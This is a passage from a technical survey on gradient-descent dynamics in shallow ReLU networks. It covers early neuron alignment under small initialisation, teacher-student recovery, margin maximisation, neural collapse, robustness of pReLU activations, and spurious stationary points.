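In the second phase, all the surviving neurons are active on every input, so the output on x_i is v·x_i, where v = Σ a_j w_j. This vector has to travel from near the origin to v*, which generally points in a different direction from the one the neurons first aligned with. The neurons therefore turn and grow at the same time, and they might separate on the way. For two balanced neurons with positive output weights and the same activation pattern, the turning equation gives

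d(u_1·u_2)/dt = (u_1·D + u_2·D)(1 − u_1·u_2).

The first factor is the sum of the two neurons' relative growth rates, so neurons move closer together while they grow and move apart while they shrink. The hardest part of the proof shows that v stays in a region where the neurons grow.

Within that region, the coordinates of v along the principal directions of the inputs reach those of v* one at a time, starting with the direction of largest variance. The appendix of *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* includes a run with 25 neurons in 16 dimensions in which the coordinates cross their targets in this order.

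The loss converges to zero, exponentially fast once v has left the neighbourhood of the origin. For a fixed α, small angles between the neurons generally remain. As α goes to zero, the final network approaches one in which every non-zero neuron is a positive multiple of v*. Such a network has an effective width of one and computes the teacher's function everywhere, including on inputs where the teacher neuron is inactive, which the training data do not contain.

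The proof requires an extremely small α, below 10^−2000 for 16 examples and 25 neurons even in the best case. In experiments with 200 neurons and up to 1,024 dimensions, Chistikov and colleagues used values of α between about 10^−8 and 16, and some inputs were slightly more than 45° from the teacher. The largest angle between active neurons at the end of training still fell as α shrank.

### Fewest directions and smallest norm can disagree

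With orthogonal inputs and covering neurons, the trained network has both the smallest norm and the fewest directions for each output sign. With correlated inputs, these can be different networks. Take the teacher v* = (0, 0, 1) and three inputs that all have label 1:

| Input | Output of neuron (−0.05, 0.2, 0.835) | Output of neuron (0.1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.7, 1) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| (−0.5, 0.7, 1) | 1 | 0 |
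| (−0.1, 0.8, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Both neurons have output weight 1 before rescaling. Together they fit all three labels with a total strength of 0.86 + 0.10 = 0.96, whereas the teacher neuron alone has strength 1. The first neuron can be shorter than the teacher because its output is slightly below the label on one input. The second neuron makes up the difference with a length of only 0.10, because it only has to output zero on the other two inputs. If it had to be perpendicular to both, its length would be about 0.26.

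Gradient flow from tiny weights nevertheless approaches the teacher neuron, which has the larger norm. When the number of inputs equals the dimension, Chistikov and colleagues give an exact condition on the angles in the data for the two criteria to agree. Under the 45° assumption, they always agree in two dimensions, so the smallest possible counterexample has three inputs.

### A linear teacher leaves the student a choice

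Suppose the teacher is linear instead, y = β θ·x, where θ has length 1 and β is positive. A ReLU network can represent it because

max(0, u·x) − max(0, −u·x) = u·x

for any vector u. A student with two neurons has to place one along θ and the other along −θ. With four neurons, it has a choice. For the teacher y = x₁ in the plane, one pair of neurons can point along (½, ½) and (−½, −½), and another along (½, −½) and (−½, ½). The first pair outputs (x₁ + x₂)/2 and the second (x₁ − x₂)/2, which add up to x₁. None of the four neurons points along the teacher's line. Their total strength is 4/√2 ≈ 2.83, compared with 2 for the aligned pair.

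Pairs tilted further also fit the labels, with total strength 2/cos γ when they make an angle γ with the teacher's line. The aligned networks always have the smallest total strength. Since max(0, t) = (t + |t|)/2, the linear parts of the neurons must satisfy Σ a_j w_j = 2βθ. By the triangle inequality, the total strength is therefore at least 2β, with equality only if every a_j w_j points along θ.

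The loss does not distinguish the aligned networks from other exact fits. Every exact fit has zero residual on every input, so training that starts at one never moves. If training tends to reach the aligned networks, the reason must be the path it takes from the starting weights.

### Width two

In *When Both Layers Learn*, Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026) study the two-neuron student, for which fitting the teacher is equivalent to recovering its directions. Even in this case, gradient descent can stall when the neurons have output weights 1 and −1 and input weights (c + 1)βθ and cβθ, with c > 0. The gradient is zero there because the network is correct wherever θ·x is positive and both neurons are off on the remaining inputs, where the network is wrong. These stationary points form a continuous family, and the loss has no direction of negative curvature at any of them, so the usual arguments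 that gradient descent escapes saddles do not apply.

Tinaz and colleagues prove that training avoids these points if the starting weights are small and the output signs differ. With Gaussian inputs and a number of samples proportional to the dimension, gradient descent on both layers recovers the two neurons exactly, and the error eventually shrinks exponentially. They call the required starting size moderately small because it does not depend on the dimension, but the constant in their proof is about 10^−357.

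With random output signs, their two-neuron runs got stuck only when both neurons had the same sign, which happens half the time, because two neurons with positive output weights cannot produce a negative output. Wider students usually have neurons of both signs, and they reached zero loss. But in a run with four neurons and ordinary starting weights, none of the neurons aligned with the teacher. Instead, the neurons of each sign summed to the right vector, much as in the example with two tilted pairs.

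### Why small weights select the aligned solution

*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, by Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), proves that every neuron aligns if the starting weights are small, whatever the width. The result is for stochastic gradient descent that trains both layers, one example at a time, on a fixed set of Gaussian inputs.

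The proof starts from the vector D at zero output. Averaged over Gaussian inputs, it is

D(w, 0) = β E[(θ·x) x, counted only where w·x > 0] = ½βθ,

whatever the direction of w. To see why, pair each input x with −x. The two are equally likely and give the same value of (θ·x)x, and w activates the neuron on exactly one of them. The average over active inputs is therefore half the average over all inputs. In the language of early alignment, the landscape G has one peak, at θ, and one valley, at −θ, and no cone boundary gets in the way.

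Let A be the size of a neuron's output weight, and let B be the component of its input weights along its target, which is θ for a positive output weight and −θ for a negative one. While the output is negligible,

dA/dt = ½βB and dB/dt = ½βA.

The sum A + B grows exponentially and the difference A − B decays, while the part of w perpendicular to θ stays near its starting size. The neuron therefore aligns with θ, and its strength becomes proportional to the square of its initial A + B. For neurons of equal starting size, the strength is proportional to (1 + cos φ)², where φ is the neuron's initial angle to the target. A neuron that starts at 60° ends up nine times as strong as one that starts at 120°.

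In the second phase, the total strength P of the neurons with a given sign approximately follows dP/dt = P(β − P) and levels off at β. Neurons of the same sign all grow at nearly the same relative rate, so each neuron's share of P hardly changes. Neurons of opposite sign point in nearly opposite directions and are rarely active on the same input, so they barely affect each other's alignment.

The trained network has an effective width of two, but all m neurons contribute to it. Every neuron has the same early growth rate, so none dominates. In high dimension, random directions are almost perpendicular to θ, so neurons that start at equal size end up contributing almost equally. With orthogonal inputs, by contrast, neurons grow at different rates, and the ones that grow early leave nothing for the others to fit.

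For a target accuracy ε, the theorem requires initial strengths of order ε⁴ and a step size of order ε³/d², ignoring logarithms. The number of examples must be of order d/ε². All neurons then end within an angle of order ε log(1/ε) of their targets. The guarantee holds only until the network first fits the teacher to accuracy ε, so it does not establish convergence if training continues.

### How small is small enough?

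The experiments suggest that alignment occurs under far less extreme conditions than the proof assumes. In the run with 1,000 neurons described earlier, every neuron was within 0.05 radians (about 3°) of its target by step 3,540, and the loss fell below 10^−6 only at step 6,440. Tsikouras and colleagues then varied the initialisation scale for 16 neurons in 20 dimensions, with 20 runs at each scale and up to 30,000 updates per run. The angles below were measured when the network fitted the data, or at the end of the run if it never did.

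| Initialisation scale α | Runs reaching loss 10^−6 | Median of the largest angle to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20 | 0.2° |
| 0.003 | 20 | 0.3° |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.8° |
| 0.03 | 20 | 2° |
| 0.1 | 0 | 6° |
| 0.3 | 0 | 17° |
| 1 | 0 | 44° |

With Xavier initialisation, a common default, the largest angle was 105° and no run reached the threshold within 15,000 updates. This agrees with the four-neuron run of Tinaz and colleagues, which also failed to align.

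The experiments also supported the formula for the shares. At widths 4, 16 and 64, the median error in a neuron's predicted share was at most about 9%, compared with roughly 20% to 35% for a prediction of equal shares. Smaller steps and more examples made the formula more accurate.

Alignment does not require Gaussian inputs. The pairing argument works for any distribution symmetric about the origin, and runs with two other such distributions gave similar results. Unequal variances matter more, because D then points along Σθ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. If θ is not a principal direction, neurons first turn toward Σθ and only later toward θ. Alignment was hardest when the teacher pointed along the direction of smallest variance. When the largest variance was ten times the smallest, no run reached the threshold in 40,000 updates, and only 14 of 20 did in 400,000 updates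 with steps a tenth as large.

Noise in the labels eventually undoes some of the alignment. With noise a tenth the size of the signal, the largest angle was about 2° after 10,000 updates but rose to 25° after 200,000, as the network fitted the noise. The shares changed by only about 3%, so long training on noisy labels seems to disturb the directions more than the shares.

### Two teacher neurons: together first, then apart

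Early alignment found all the directions the student needed for a linear teacher. It does not do so for the teacher

y = max(0, v₁·x) + max(0, v₂·x),

where v₁ and v₂ have length 1 and are at most 90° apart. For Gaussian inputs, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, prove that G has its highest point at the bisector of the two teacher neurons. A student neuron with tiny weights turns toward the bisector unless it starts pointing exactly the opposite way. For two teacher neurons this peak persists up to an angle of about 127.5°, and beyond that the bisector is no longer even a local maximum.

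Li and colleagues study a student network with two neurons, both with output weight fixed at 1, trained by gradient flow with unlimited data. Starting from small, balanced weights, both neurons turn toward the bisector of the teacher neurons and grow until they are near a saddle point where the two are identical. For perpendicular teacher neurons, the loss at this point is 13% of its initial value, even though the student has learned only one direction. The neurons then separate, and each converges to a different teacher neuron.

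Near the saddle, the difference between the two student neurons grows exponentially, and fastest within the plane of the teacher neurons. The growth rate is 0.60 when the teacher neurons are at 90° but only 0.17 at 30°, so the student neurons take much longer to separate when the teacher neurons are similar. The escape time also grows like the logarithm of the input dimension, because a random starting vector has only a small component in that plane. Li and colleagues prove this for starting weights that meet extra conditions, which random weights satisfy with constant probability. In their simulations, a higher dimension increased the time spent near the saddle but hardly affected the time from escape to convergence.

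They also show that every stationary point at which both student neurons are non-zero is either a global minimum or a saddle with a direction of negative curvature. As a result, gradient flow recovers both teacher neurons from almost every starting point, whatever the initialisation scale. In this case, small initial weights determine only the path that training takes.

*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) studies two-neuron students whose output weights are always optimal for the current hidden weights. It finds no local minimum with loss above zero when the teacher's output weights have the same sign. If the signs differ, there are local minima where both student neurons align with the same teacher neuron, so the other is not recovered.

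With ordinary gradient flow on finite data, the student networks succeeded less often with more teacher neurons and more often with higher input dimension. Teachers with similar neurons were the hardest to learn, even though all their output weights had the same sign. Many failures occurred because the kinks of student neurons moved outside the range of the data, leaving those neurons either inactive or linear on all of it. These networks have trainable biases, which the two-neuron proof does not cover, so the absence of bad minima in the two-neuron case is a poor guide to larger problems. Training the output weights faster or the biases more slowly raised the success rate substantially.

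### Weights outside the teacher's directions

A student neuron can point partly along the teacher's directions and partly elsewhere. If it starts tiny and then grows along the teacher's directions, the part pointing elsewhere becomes negligible. With starting weights of ordinary size, that part does not become negligible, and training can increase the test error it causes.

*Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Demir and Doğan, 2026) splits each neuron's input weights into a part within the teacher's subspace and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part responds only to input features unrelated to the label. At the start, these parts are independent across neurons, so their effects on the output largely cancel in a wide network. But each training example updates all the neurons with the same residual and along the same input, so the perpendicular parts gradually become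 correlated and their effects cancel less.

In a simulation with 1,000 ReLU neurons in 1,000 dimensions, the strongest shared pattern had a variance of about 63, whereas random weights would give at most about 4. Divided among the neurons, this was 5.5% of the variance in the perpendicular parts but 40% of the variance in the useful parts. The pattern's variance per neuron stayed about the same when the dimension and width were halved, so it does not appear to be a small-network effect.

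They then fixed the directions of the perpendicular parts at their starting values and trained everything else. In a network with 300 ReLU neurons, this gave a lower test error than ordinary training, and the useful parts grew at a similar rate. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from preventing the correlations, because fixing the directions also stopped the perpendicular parts from growing. The method also requires knowing the teacher's subspace. Their theory covers smooth activations rather than the ReLU.

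## Classification: alignment followed by margin maximisation

With the logistic loss, the weights keep growing without bound, whereas in regression training stops once the network fits the labels. Multiplying all the weights of a shallow ReLU network by c > 0 multiplies its output by c², which doesn't change the predicted classes. The resulting classifier therefore depends only on the limiting direction of θ, the vector of all the weights.

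The margin of a classifier h is the smallest value of y_i h(x_i) over the training examples, and it is positive when h classifies them all correctly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss moves a linear classifier toward the direction with the largest margin, where the boundary is as far as possible from the nearest example. The direction improves only logarithmically as the loss falls, so the loss must fall by orders of magnitude for a small improvement.

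### The normalised margin and KKT points

Scaling up a network's weights can increase its margin, so margins must be divided by ‖θ‖² to be compared fairly. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, showed that gradient flow increases a smoothed version of this normalised margin once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every example correctly. For the logistic loss, this happens once the sum of the losses falls below ln 2.

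The argument is shortest for the exponential loss. Let q_i = y_i h(x_i) and S = Σ_i exp(−q_i). The smoothed margin is ln(1/S)/‖θ‖². Because the output scales with the square of the weights,

θ·dθ/dt = 2 Σ_i q_i exp(−q_i) ≥ 2 S ln(1/S).

The loss S falls at rate ‖dθ/dt‖², of which the growth in ‖θ‖ accounts for (θ·dθ/dt)²/‖θ‖². Therefore, ln(1/S) grows by at least as large a factor as ‖θ‖². When θ also changes direction, the loss falls faster, so the smoothed margin strictly increases. The difference between the smoothed and true normalised margins vanishes as the weights grow.

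Maximising the normalised margin is the same problem as minimising ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i h(x_i) ≥ 1 for every i. A Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point, or KKT point, is a set of weights that meets these constraints and the first-order conditions for a minimum. These conditions require numbers c_i ≥ 0, non-zero only for examples with y_i h(x_i) = 1, such that θ = Σ_i c_i y_i ∇h(x_i). For neuron j of a ReLU network, this means

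w_j = a_j Σ_i c_i y_i x_i, summed over its active inputs.

Each neuron is therefore parallel to a weighted sum of its active inputs, much like an extremal vector, but with weights c_i concentrated on the hardest examples. Two neurons with the same activation pattern and output sign must point in the same direction, unless an input lies exactly at the kink of either neuron. KKT points also have |a_j| = ‖w_j‖, which *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows for the leaky ReLU.

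Lyu and Li proved that every limit point of the direction of θ is the direction of a KKT point. They could not rule out that the direction keeps circling without converging, and they constructed a smooth function with the same scaling property for which this happens. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the direction converges for a broad class of networks that includes ReLU networks. Neither result restricts the width or the initialisation scale. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the KKT result to other steepest-descent methods, each of which measures the size of the weights differently.

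Gradient flow approaches the limit very slowly. For a shallow network, ‖θ‖² grows only like log t, and the loss falls like 1/(t log t). Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 passes through the data. With a constant step size, the normalised margin reached only about 0.00018. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the loss fell below 10^−800.

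### A KKT point need not have the best margin

For a linear classifier, the constraints are linear in the weights, so every KKT point has the largest possible margin. A ReLU network's output is not linear in its weights, so the network can have several KKT points with different margins.

The two inputs from the discussion of early alignment, which are 127° apart, illustrate this. The inputs x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) both have label 1. One KKT point has a neuron along each input, each with strength 1, for a total of 2. Another has a single neuron along (1, 2), which must have strength √5 ≈ 2.24 to output 1 on both inputs. Since ‖θ‖² is twice the total strength, the normalised margin is 0.25 for the first and 0.224 for the second, and 0.25 is the largest that any network can achieve on these data.

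Early alignment can lead to either KKT point. Positive neurons that start active on both inputs turn toward (1, 2) and stay there, because the two examples keep equal losses and so have equal weight in the gradient. If a network has no other positive neurons, it ends at the worse KKT point, however long it trains.

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) show in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that if no neuron's input is exactly zero on any training example in the limit, then each layer is locally optimal for margin maximisation with the other layers held fixed, though it may not be globally optimal.

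### Infinitely wide networks

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, found conditions under which the limit does have the best margin. They describe an infinitely wide network by a distribution over neurons and follow that distribution as it moves. Their theorem states that the limit maximises the margin among all functions with variation norm at most 1. It requires the following:

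- The initial neurons point in every direction, so that none is missing.
- The distribution of strength over directions converges, and so do the relative weights that the loss gives to the examples.
- A neuron's output is a smooth function of its weights, which excludes the ReLU but allows its square.

The first condition removes the problem in the 127° example, since some neurons will start near x₁ and others near x₂. The theorem fails without it. For instance, if all neurons start at the same point, they stay together and act as a single neuron.

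The second condition is an assumption about the outcome of training, and Chizat and Bach could not prove it. They have a version for the ReLU, but it replaces the finite training set with a continuous distribution of inputs and adds an assumption they describe as arguably too strong. The theorem gives no training time or sufficient finite width, but it implies that the margin approaches the optimum as width and time both go to infinity.

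Small initial weights are not needed here. In one experiment, Chizat and Bach started a ReLU network from weights with standard deviation 40. The network first trained in the lazy regime and approached the max-margin classifier of a fixed kernel, but it later moved away from that classifier and eventually approached the variation-norm solution. The lazy regime can be temporary in classification because the weights keep growing after the network has fitted the data.

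The variation norm matters most when only a few input coordinates determine the class. Chizat and Bach placed nine clusters in a plane, gave each a random label and added coordinates containing only noise. Training both layers of a network of 1,000 ReLU neurons gave a lower test error than training only the output layer, which leads to a kernel classifier. With only two input coordinates, training both layers gave decision boundaries made of straight pieces, while training only the output layer gave smooth curves.

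### Orthogonally separable data

For networks of ordinary width, proofs that identify the limit rely on early alignment to determine the activation patterns. The best-understood case is orthogonally separable data, where the inner product of two inputs is positive if they share a label and negative otherwise. Phuong and Lampert (2021) showed in *The inductive bias of ReLU networks on orthogonally separable data* that on such data the network converges to a combination of two max-margin classifiers, one for each class, whatever its width.

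When a neuron with positive output weight reaches the boundary w·x_k = 0, it is turning toward D, which is proportional to the sum of y_i x_i over its active inputs. Orthogonal separability makes the inner product of y_i x_i and y_k x_k positive for every pair, so D·(y_k x_k) is positive too. The neuron can therefore switch on but not off for an x_k with a positive label, and off but not on for one with a negative label. Unless it becomes inactive on every example, it ends up active on all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

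With exactly orthogonal inputs, covering neurons must be present from the start, and they are exponentially rare. On orthogonally separable data, by contrast, a neuron with positive output weight only has to start active on one positive example, which happens with probability at least one half. Ten neurons of each output sign therefore give both classes a suitable neuron with probability at least 99.8%.

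Phuong and Lampert assumed that the neurons reach these activation patterns. Wang and Pilanci proved in 2022 that they do if α is small enough, but did not specify how small. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, quantified both how small α must be and how long alignment takes. If μ is the smallest cosine between any y_i x_i and y_k x_k, every neuron reaches its final pattern within a time of order log n/√μ when training on the sum of the losses rather than their average.

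The bound comes from adding up the times between a neuron's activation switches. A neuron switches at most once on each example. For inputs of length 1, a neuron with k active inputs, all from one class, has a driving vector of length at least k√μ, because the inputs partly point the same way. Its next switch therefore takes a time of order 1/(k√μ). As the neuron loses the examples of one class and gains those of the other, k falls and then rises, and the sum of the 1/k terms grows like log n.

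Alignment must finish before the neurons become large, so the proof requires the initialisation scale α to be at most of order exp(−(n/√μ) log n). For 100 examples and μ = 0.1, this is about 10^−630 if the constants are 1. The time bound is informative, but this scale is far too small for the result to describe real training.

After alignment, the positive neurons form a linear network that is active only on the positive examples, and the negative neurons form one that is active only on the negative examples. Min and colleagues prove that the loss then falls at least as fast as 1/t. The general theory gives the slightly faster rate 1/(t log t), but not the time at which the decrease begins. They also prove that the stable rank of the input-weight matrix is at most 2 in the limit. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, and it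 is close to 1 when all the rows are nearly parallel.

The theory was tested on MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1. Raw images cannot have negative inner products because their pixels are non-negative, but once the mean image was subtracted, the inner products of most pairs had the sign the theory requires. The network had 50 neurons and unbalanced initial weights with standard deviation 10^−6. After about 2,000 iterations, the neurons pointed toward the sum of the images in their own class, and after about 3,000 the loss began to fall. The stable rank dropped to almost 1 rather than 2 because the two centred classes point in nearly opposite directions.

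The alignment with the class sums weakened as the loss fell. Min and colleagues suspect this is because the images satisfy the separability condition only approximately. But some weakening would occur even on data that satisfied it exactly, because the direction with the largest margin usually differs from the class average.

### From class averages to neural collapse

*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, from October 2025, describes the limit in full. Let u₊ be the unit vector with the largest margin on the positive examples alone, and let γ₊ be that margin, the smallest value of u₊·x_i over those examples. Define u₋ and γ₋ in the same way for the negative examples. Up to a constant factor, the trained network approaches

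h(x) = (1/γ₊) max(0, u₊·x) − (1/γ₋) max(0, u₋·x).

The network has an effective width of two, and the factors 1/γ₊ and 1/γ₋ give both classes the same margin. The neurons first turn toward the class averages, then drift toward u₊ and u₋ as the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the loss.

This KKT point also has the best margin of any shallow ReLU network. The vector u₊ is a non-negative combination Σ c_i x_i of the positive examples closest to the boundary, and taking its inner product with u₊ gives Σ c_i = 1/γ₊. In any network with y_i h(x_i) ≥ 1 for all i, the positive neurons must together contribute at least 1 on each positive example, so the sum of these contributions weighted by c_i is at least 1/γ₊. Each neuron contributes to this sum at most its strength times the length of Σ c_i x_i over its active inputs. That length is at most 1, since removing terms from a sum of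 vectors with positive inner products only shortens it. The positive neurons must therefore have total strength at least 1/γ₊, and by the same argument the negative neurons must have at least 1/γ₋.

The limit explains neural collapse, a pattern researchers first observed in deep classifiers late in training. The features (the outputs of the last hidden layer) become nearly the same for all examples of a class, while the class averages move as far apart as they can. In the shallow network, the features of a positive example x are u₊·x times a fixed vector, so they collapse onto a line rather than a point. The features of the two classes are perpendicular because different neurons produce them.

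The theorem also covers more than two classes, under stricter conditions. Every neuron must start fairly well aligned with one class. For three classes with inputs of equal length, the separability condition requires a cosine above about 0.8 between any two inputs of the same class, even if the classes are as far apart as possible. An experiment on the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2 nevertheless gave the predicted structure. Three principal components described the trained network's features with a relative error of about 0.2%, compared with about 61% for the images themselves.

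### Symmetric and nearly orthogonal data

The limit can also be a linear classifier. Lyu, Li and colleagues proved this for leaky ReLU networks with small initial weights, trained on linearly separable data in which every example (x, y) has a mirror image (−x, −y). As with a linear teacher and Gaussian inputs, the symmetry makes D the same for every neuron, so all neurons turn toward D or −D.

For such data, a linear function also has the best margin. *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* (2024) writes a ReLU or leaky ReLU as the sum of a linear function and a multiple of the absolute value. The absolute values give the same output on x and −x, so they raise the margin on one member of a mirror pair by exactly as much as they lower it on the other, and removing them cannot reduce the overall margin. The argument depends on the symmetry. Lyu, Li and colleagues show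 that a slight change to the data can make gradient flow end at a linear classifier that does not have the best margin.

When all inputs are nearly orthogonal, regardless of label, the outcome depends on the activation function. Frei, Vardi and colleagues showed in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (2022) that gradient flow with the leaky ReLU produces an input-weight matrix of rank at most two. This follows from the KKT conditions. A leaky neuron receives some gradient from every example, so neurons whose output weights have the same sign end up with the same activation pattern and therefore the same direction.

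*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (Kou et al., 2023) extended this kind of result to gradient descent with finite steps. Both papers train only the input weights. For the leaky ReLU, the stable rank for neurons of each sign converges to 1. For the ordinary ReLU, Kou and colleagues prove only that the stable rank stays below a constant.

Neurons can point in many directions even when their stable rank is bounded. Suppose the inputs are orthonormal and each positive neuron is an equal sum of a random half of the positive examples. Nearly every neuron then has its own direction, and the typical angle between two of them is 60°. But their shared component along the sum of all the positive examples accounts for half of their total squared length, so the stable rank of this group is about 2, although its effective width may be in the hundreds.

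### Two effective neurons are easy to fool

A network whose neurons point in only a few directions can classify new examples well and still be sensitive to small, deliberately chosen changes in its input. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) describes a setting with d-dimensional inputs where some network is robust to any perturbation of size up to about √d, but gradient flow converges to a network that much smaller perturbations can fool. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extended this to clustered data in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Their result holds for any initialisation, but it does not identify the function the network learns.

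Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, trace the weakness to early alignment. In their model, the data form K tight clusters, or subclasses, whose centres are orthogonal and have length 1. The first K₁ clusters have label 1 and the other K₂ have label −1. They argue that ReLU neurons started from small weights learn only the average direction of each class. The trained network is then proportional to

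F(x) = max(0, sum of x's components along the positive centres) − max(0, sum of its components along the negative centres).

F equals 1 at every positive centre. Subtracting 1/K from each positive component and adding 1/K to each negative one lowers F by K₁/K + K₂/K = 1, which brings the input to the decision boundary. This perturbation has length only 1/√K, which is 0.32 for 10 clusters and 0.1 for 100. A slightly larger perturbation in the same direction flips the prediction. Two centres with different labels are √2 apart, so no classifier can keep every centre more than √2/2 ≈ 0.71 from its decision boundary.

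Min and Vidal's remedy is a modified activation, pReLU, in which a neuron outputs

a_j max(0, w_j·x)^p / ‖w_j‖^(p−1).

For an input of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by the (p−1)th power of the cosine between x and w_j. A neuron therefore responds much less to inputs far from its direction. When p is at least 3, they expect neurons to align with individual cluster centres. A network with one such neuron per cluster withstands almost any perturbation shorter than 0.71.

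With the ordinary ReLU (p = 1), learning the cluster centres would not be enough to make the network robust. Even if each cluster has its own neuron, an attacker can add a small amount to all K₂ negative components at once and reach the decision boundary with a perturbation of length 1/√(K₂ + 1). Higher powers p make these small responses negligible. A ReLU network with suitable biases can achieve a similar effect, but Min and Vidal say that gradient flow does not find such a network.

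Min and Vidal conjecture the training outcomes and prove part of the alignment. When the training set consists of the exact cluster centres, they show that a positive neuron close to the class average stays close to it if p = 1 and moves away if p is at least 3. This does not show that neurons starting elsewhere reach the average. If the centres are exactly orthogonal and p = 1, those neurons can reach it only if they start active on every centre of their class.

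In their first test, they used stochastic gradient descent to train a network of 2,000 neurons on 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions. Six of the clusters were positive, and the initial weights had standard deviation 10^−7. With p = 1, the trained function was close to F and the dominant neurons pointed along the two class averages. With p = 3, they pointed along the 10 cluster centres and the network was much more robust. The result for p = 1 also fits the theory of orthogonal inputs, in which the positive neurons that start active on all the positive centres grow fastest, since a network of this width should contain about 16 such neurons.

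A second test had 20 clusters, 12 of them negative, and again agreed with the conjecture. Only about one neuron in 8,000 has a negative output weight and starts active on all 12 negative centres. The agreement may be approximate, because a neuron active on 11 of the 12 is within 17° of the average.

Min and Vidal also trained pReLU networks on all ten MNIST digits. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, averaged over five runs, when an attacker may change each image by a limited amount.

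| Allowed change | p = 1 (ReLU) | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| Each pixel by up to 0.05 | 51.2 | 84.4 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| Each pixel by up to 0.1 | 4.0 | 34.6 | 52.2 | 63.7 |
| Euclidean length up to 1 | 30.1 | 64.0 | 72.6 | 77.5 |
| Euclidean length up to 2 | 0.7 | 10.1 | 16.5 | 23.9 |

The gain in robustness is large, and accuracy on unchanged images barely falls. But these networks were trained with Adam from ordinary initial weights, so the results are better evidence that the modified activation works than that early alignment explains why. Min and Vidal also trained 500 neurons to tell even digits from odd ones, a task in which each class has five natural subclasses. pReLU again improved robustness, but its neurons did not learn the individual digits. The features did have a higher stable rank than with the ReLU, so the network kept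 more distinctions within each class. Larger p also improved both accuracy and robustness on photographs from the Caltech256 collection, whose 256 object categories were combined into 10 arbitrary groups. The inputs in that experiment were features from a pretrained network.

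## When alignment stops the network from fitting the data

Early alignment can leave a network with too few directions to fit its labels. When the inputs are only weakly correlated, every training point keeps an active neuron of the right sign, which is enough for training to reach zero loss. This is not enough when the inputs are strongly correlated, because the neurons may all be active on the same points, and then they can only produce a linear function of the data. Boursier and Flammarion prove that this happens for a dataset of three points, however wide the network is.

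### Three points that a wide network cannot fit

Their theorem covers one-dimensional data with inputs near −1, 0 and 1, outer labels near 1, and a small positive label in the middle. Each number can vary within a range of up to about 1/6, so the failure does not depend on an exact coincidence. For example, take the inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with labels 1, 0.1 and 1. With the constant coordinate for the bias, the inputs are x₁ = (−0.9, 1), x₂ = (0, 1) and x₃ = (0.9, 1). Two neurons are enough to fit these points exactly:

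max(0, 1.056x + 0.05) + max(0, −1.056x + 0.05).

All three labels are positive, and so is the inner product of any two inputs, as in the earlier example with two inputs 53° apart. Every neuron with positive output weight that starts active on at least one point therefore settles on the only extremal vector, (0, 0.7). If the initial directions are uniformly random, about 73% of the neurons with positive output weight end up there. The rest start inactive on every point and never move. Neurons with negative output weight do not grow in this phase.

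In the second phase, the aligned neurons grow. They are active on all three points, so their total output there is linear in x, and it approaches the least-squares line, which in this example is the constant 0.7. Once these neurons reach a small fixed size, the remaining growth is too fast for the negative neurons to become large or for the positive ones to separate.

In the third phase, the weights converge exponentially fast to a point where the network's output on the training inputs matches the least-squares line. The squared loss has fallen from 0.335 to 0.09. Training stops at this spurious stationary point even though the loss is still above its global minimum.

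The residuals at this point are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. They determine D in each cone, and D determines how a small neuron there would behave.

| Active points | D | Positive output weight | Negative output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 0.1 x₁ | would grow | shrinks |
| x₁ and x₂ | −0.1 x₃ | would grow | shrinks |
| all three | 0 | does not move | does not move |
| x₂ and x₃ | −0.1 x₁ | would grow | shrinks |
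| x₃ only | 0.1 x₃ | would grow | shrinks |

A positive neuron in any of the four cones with one or two active points would grow and lower the loss, but all the positive neurons that started in those cones left during early alignment. Making the network wider does not help, because the additional neurons that start in these cones leave too. Training for longer does not help either, because D is zero for every neuron that contributes to the output. The theorem's threshold for α depends on the data but not on the width, so the result also holds for infinitely many neurons.

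Boursier and Flammarion also tested a dataset slightly outside the theorem's range, with inputs −0.75, −0.5 and 0.125 and labels 1.1, 0.1 and 0.8. They trained 200,000 neurons from α = 10^−3 for two million steps. The network converged to the least-squares line, which misses the middle label by about 0.57. The extremal vector and the least-squares solution are about 16° apart here, so the neurons had to turn together as they grew.

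If every neuron starts with |a_j| > ‖w_j‖, balancedness keeps all output weights away from zero, and the end point is a local minimum. If the neurons start exactly balanced, some can shrink to zero in the limit. A small perturbation in the right direction would then let such a neuron grow and reduce the loss, so the end point is a saddle.

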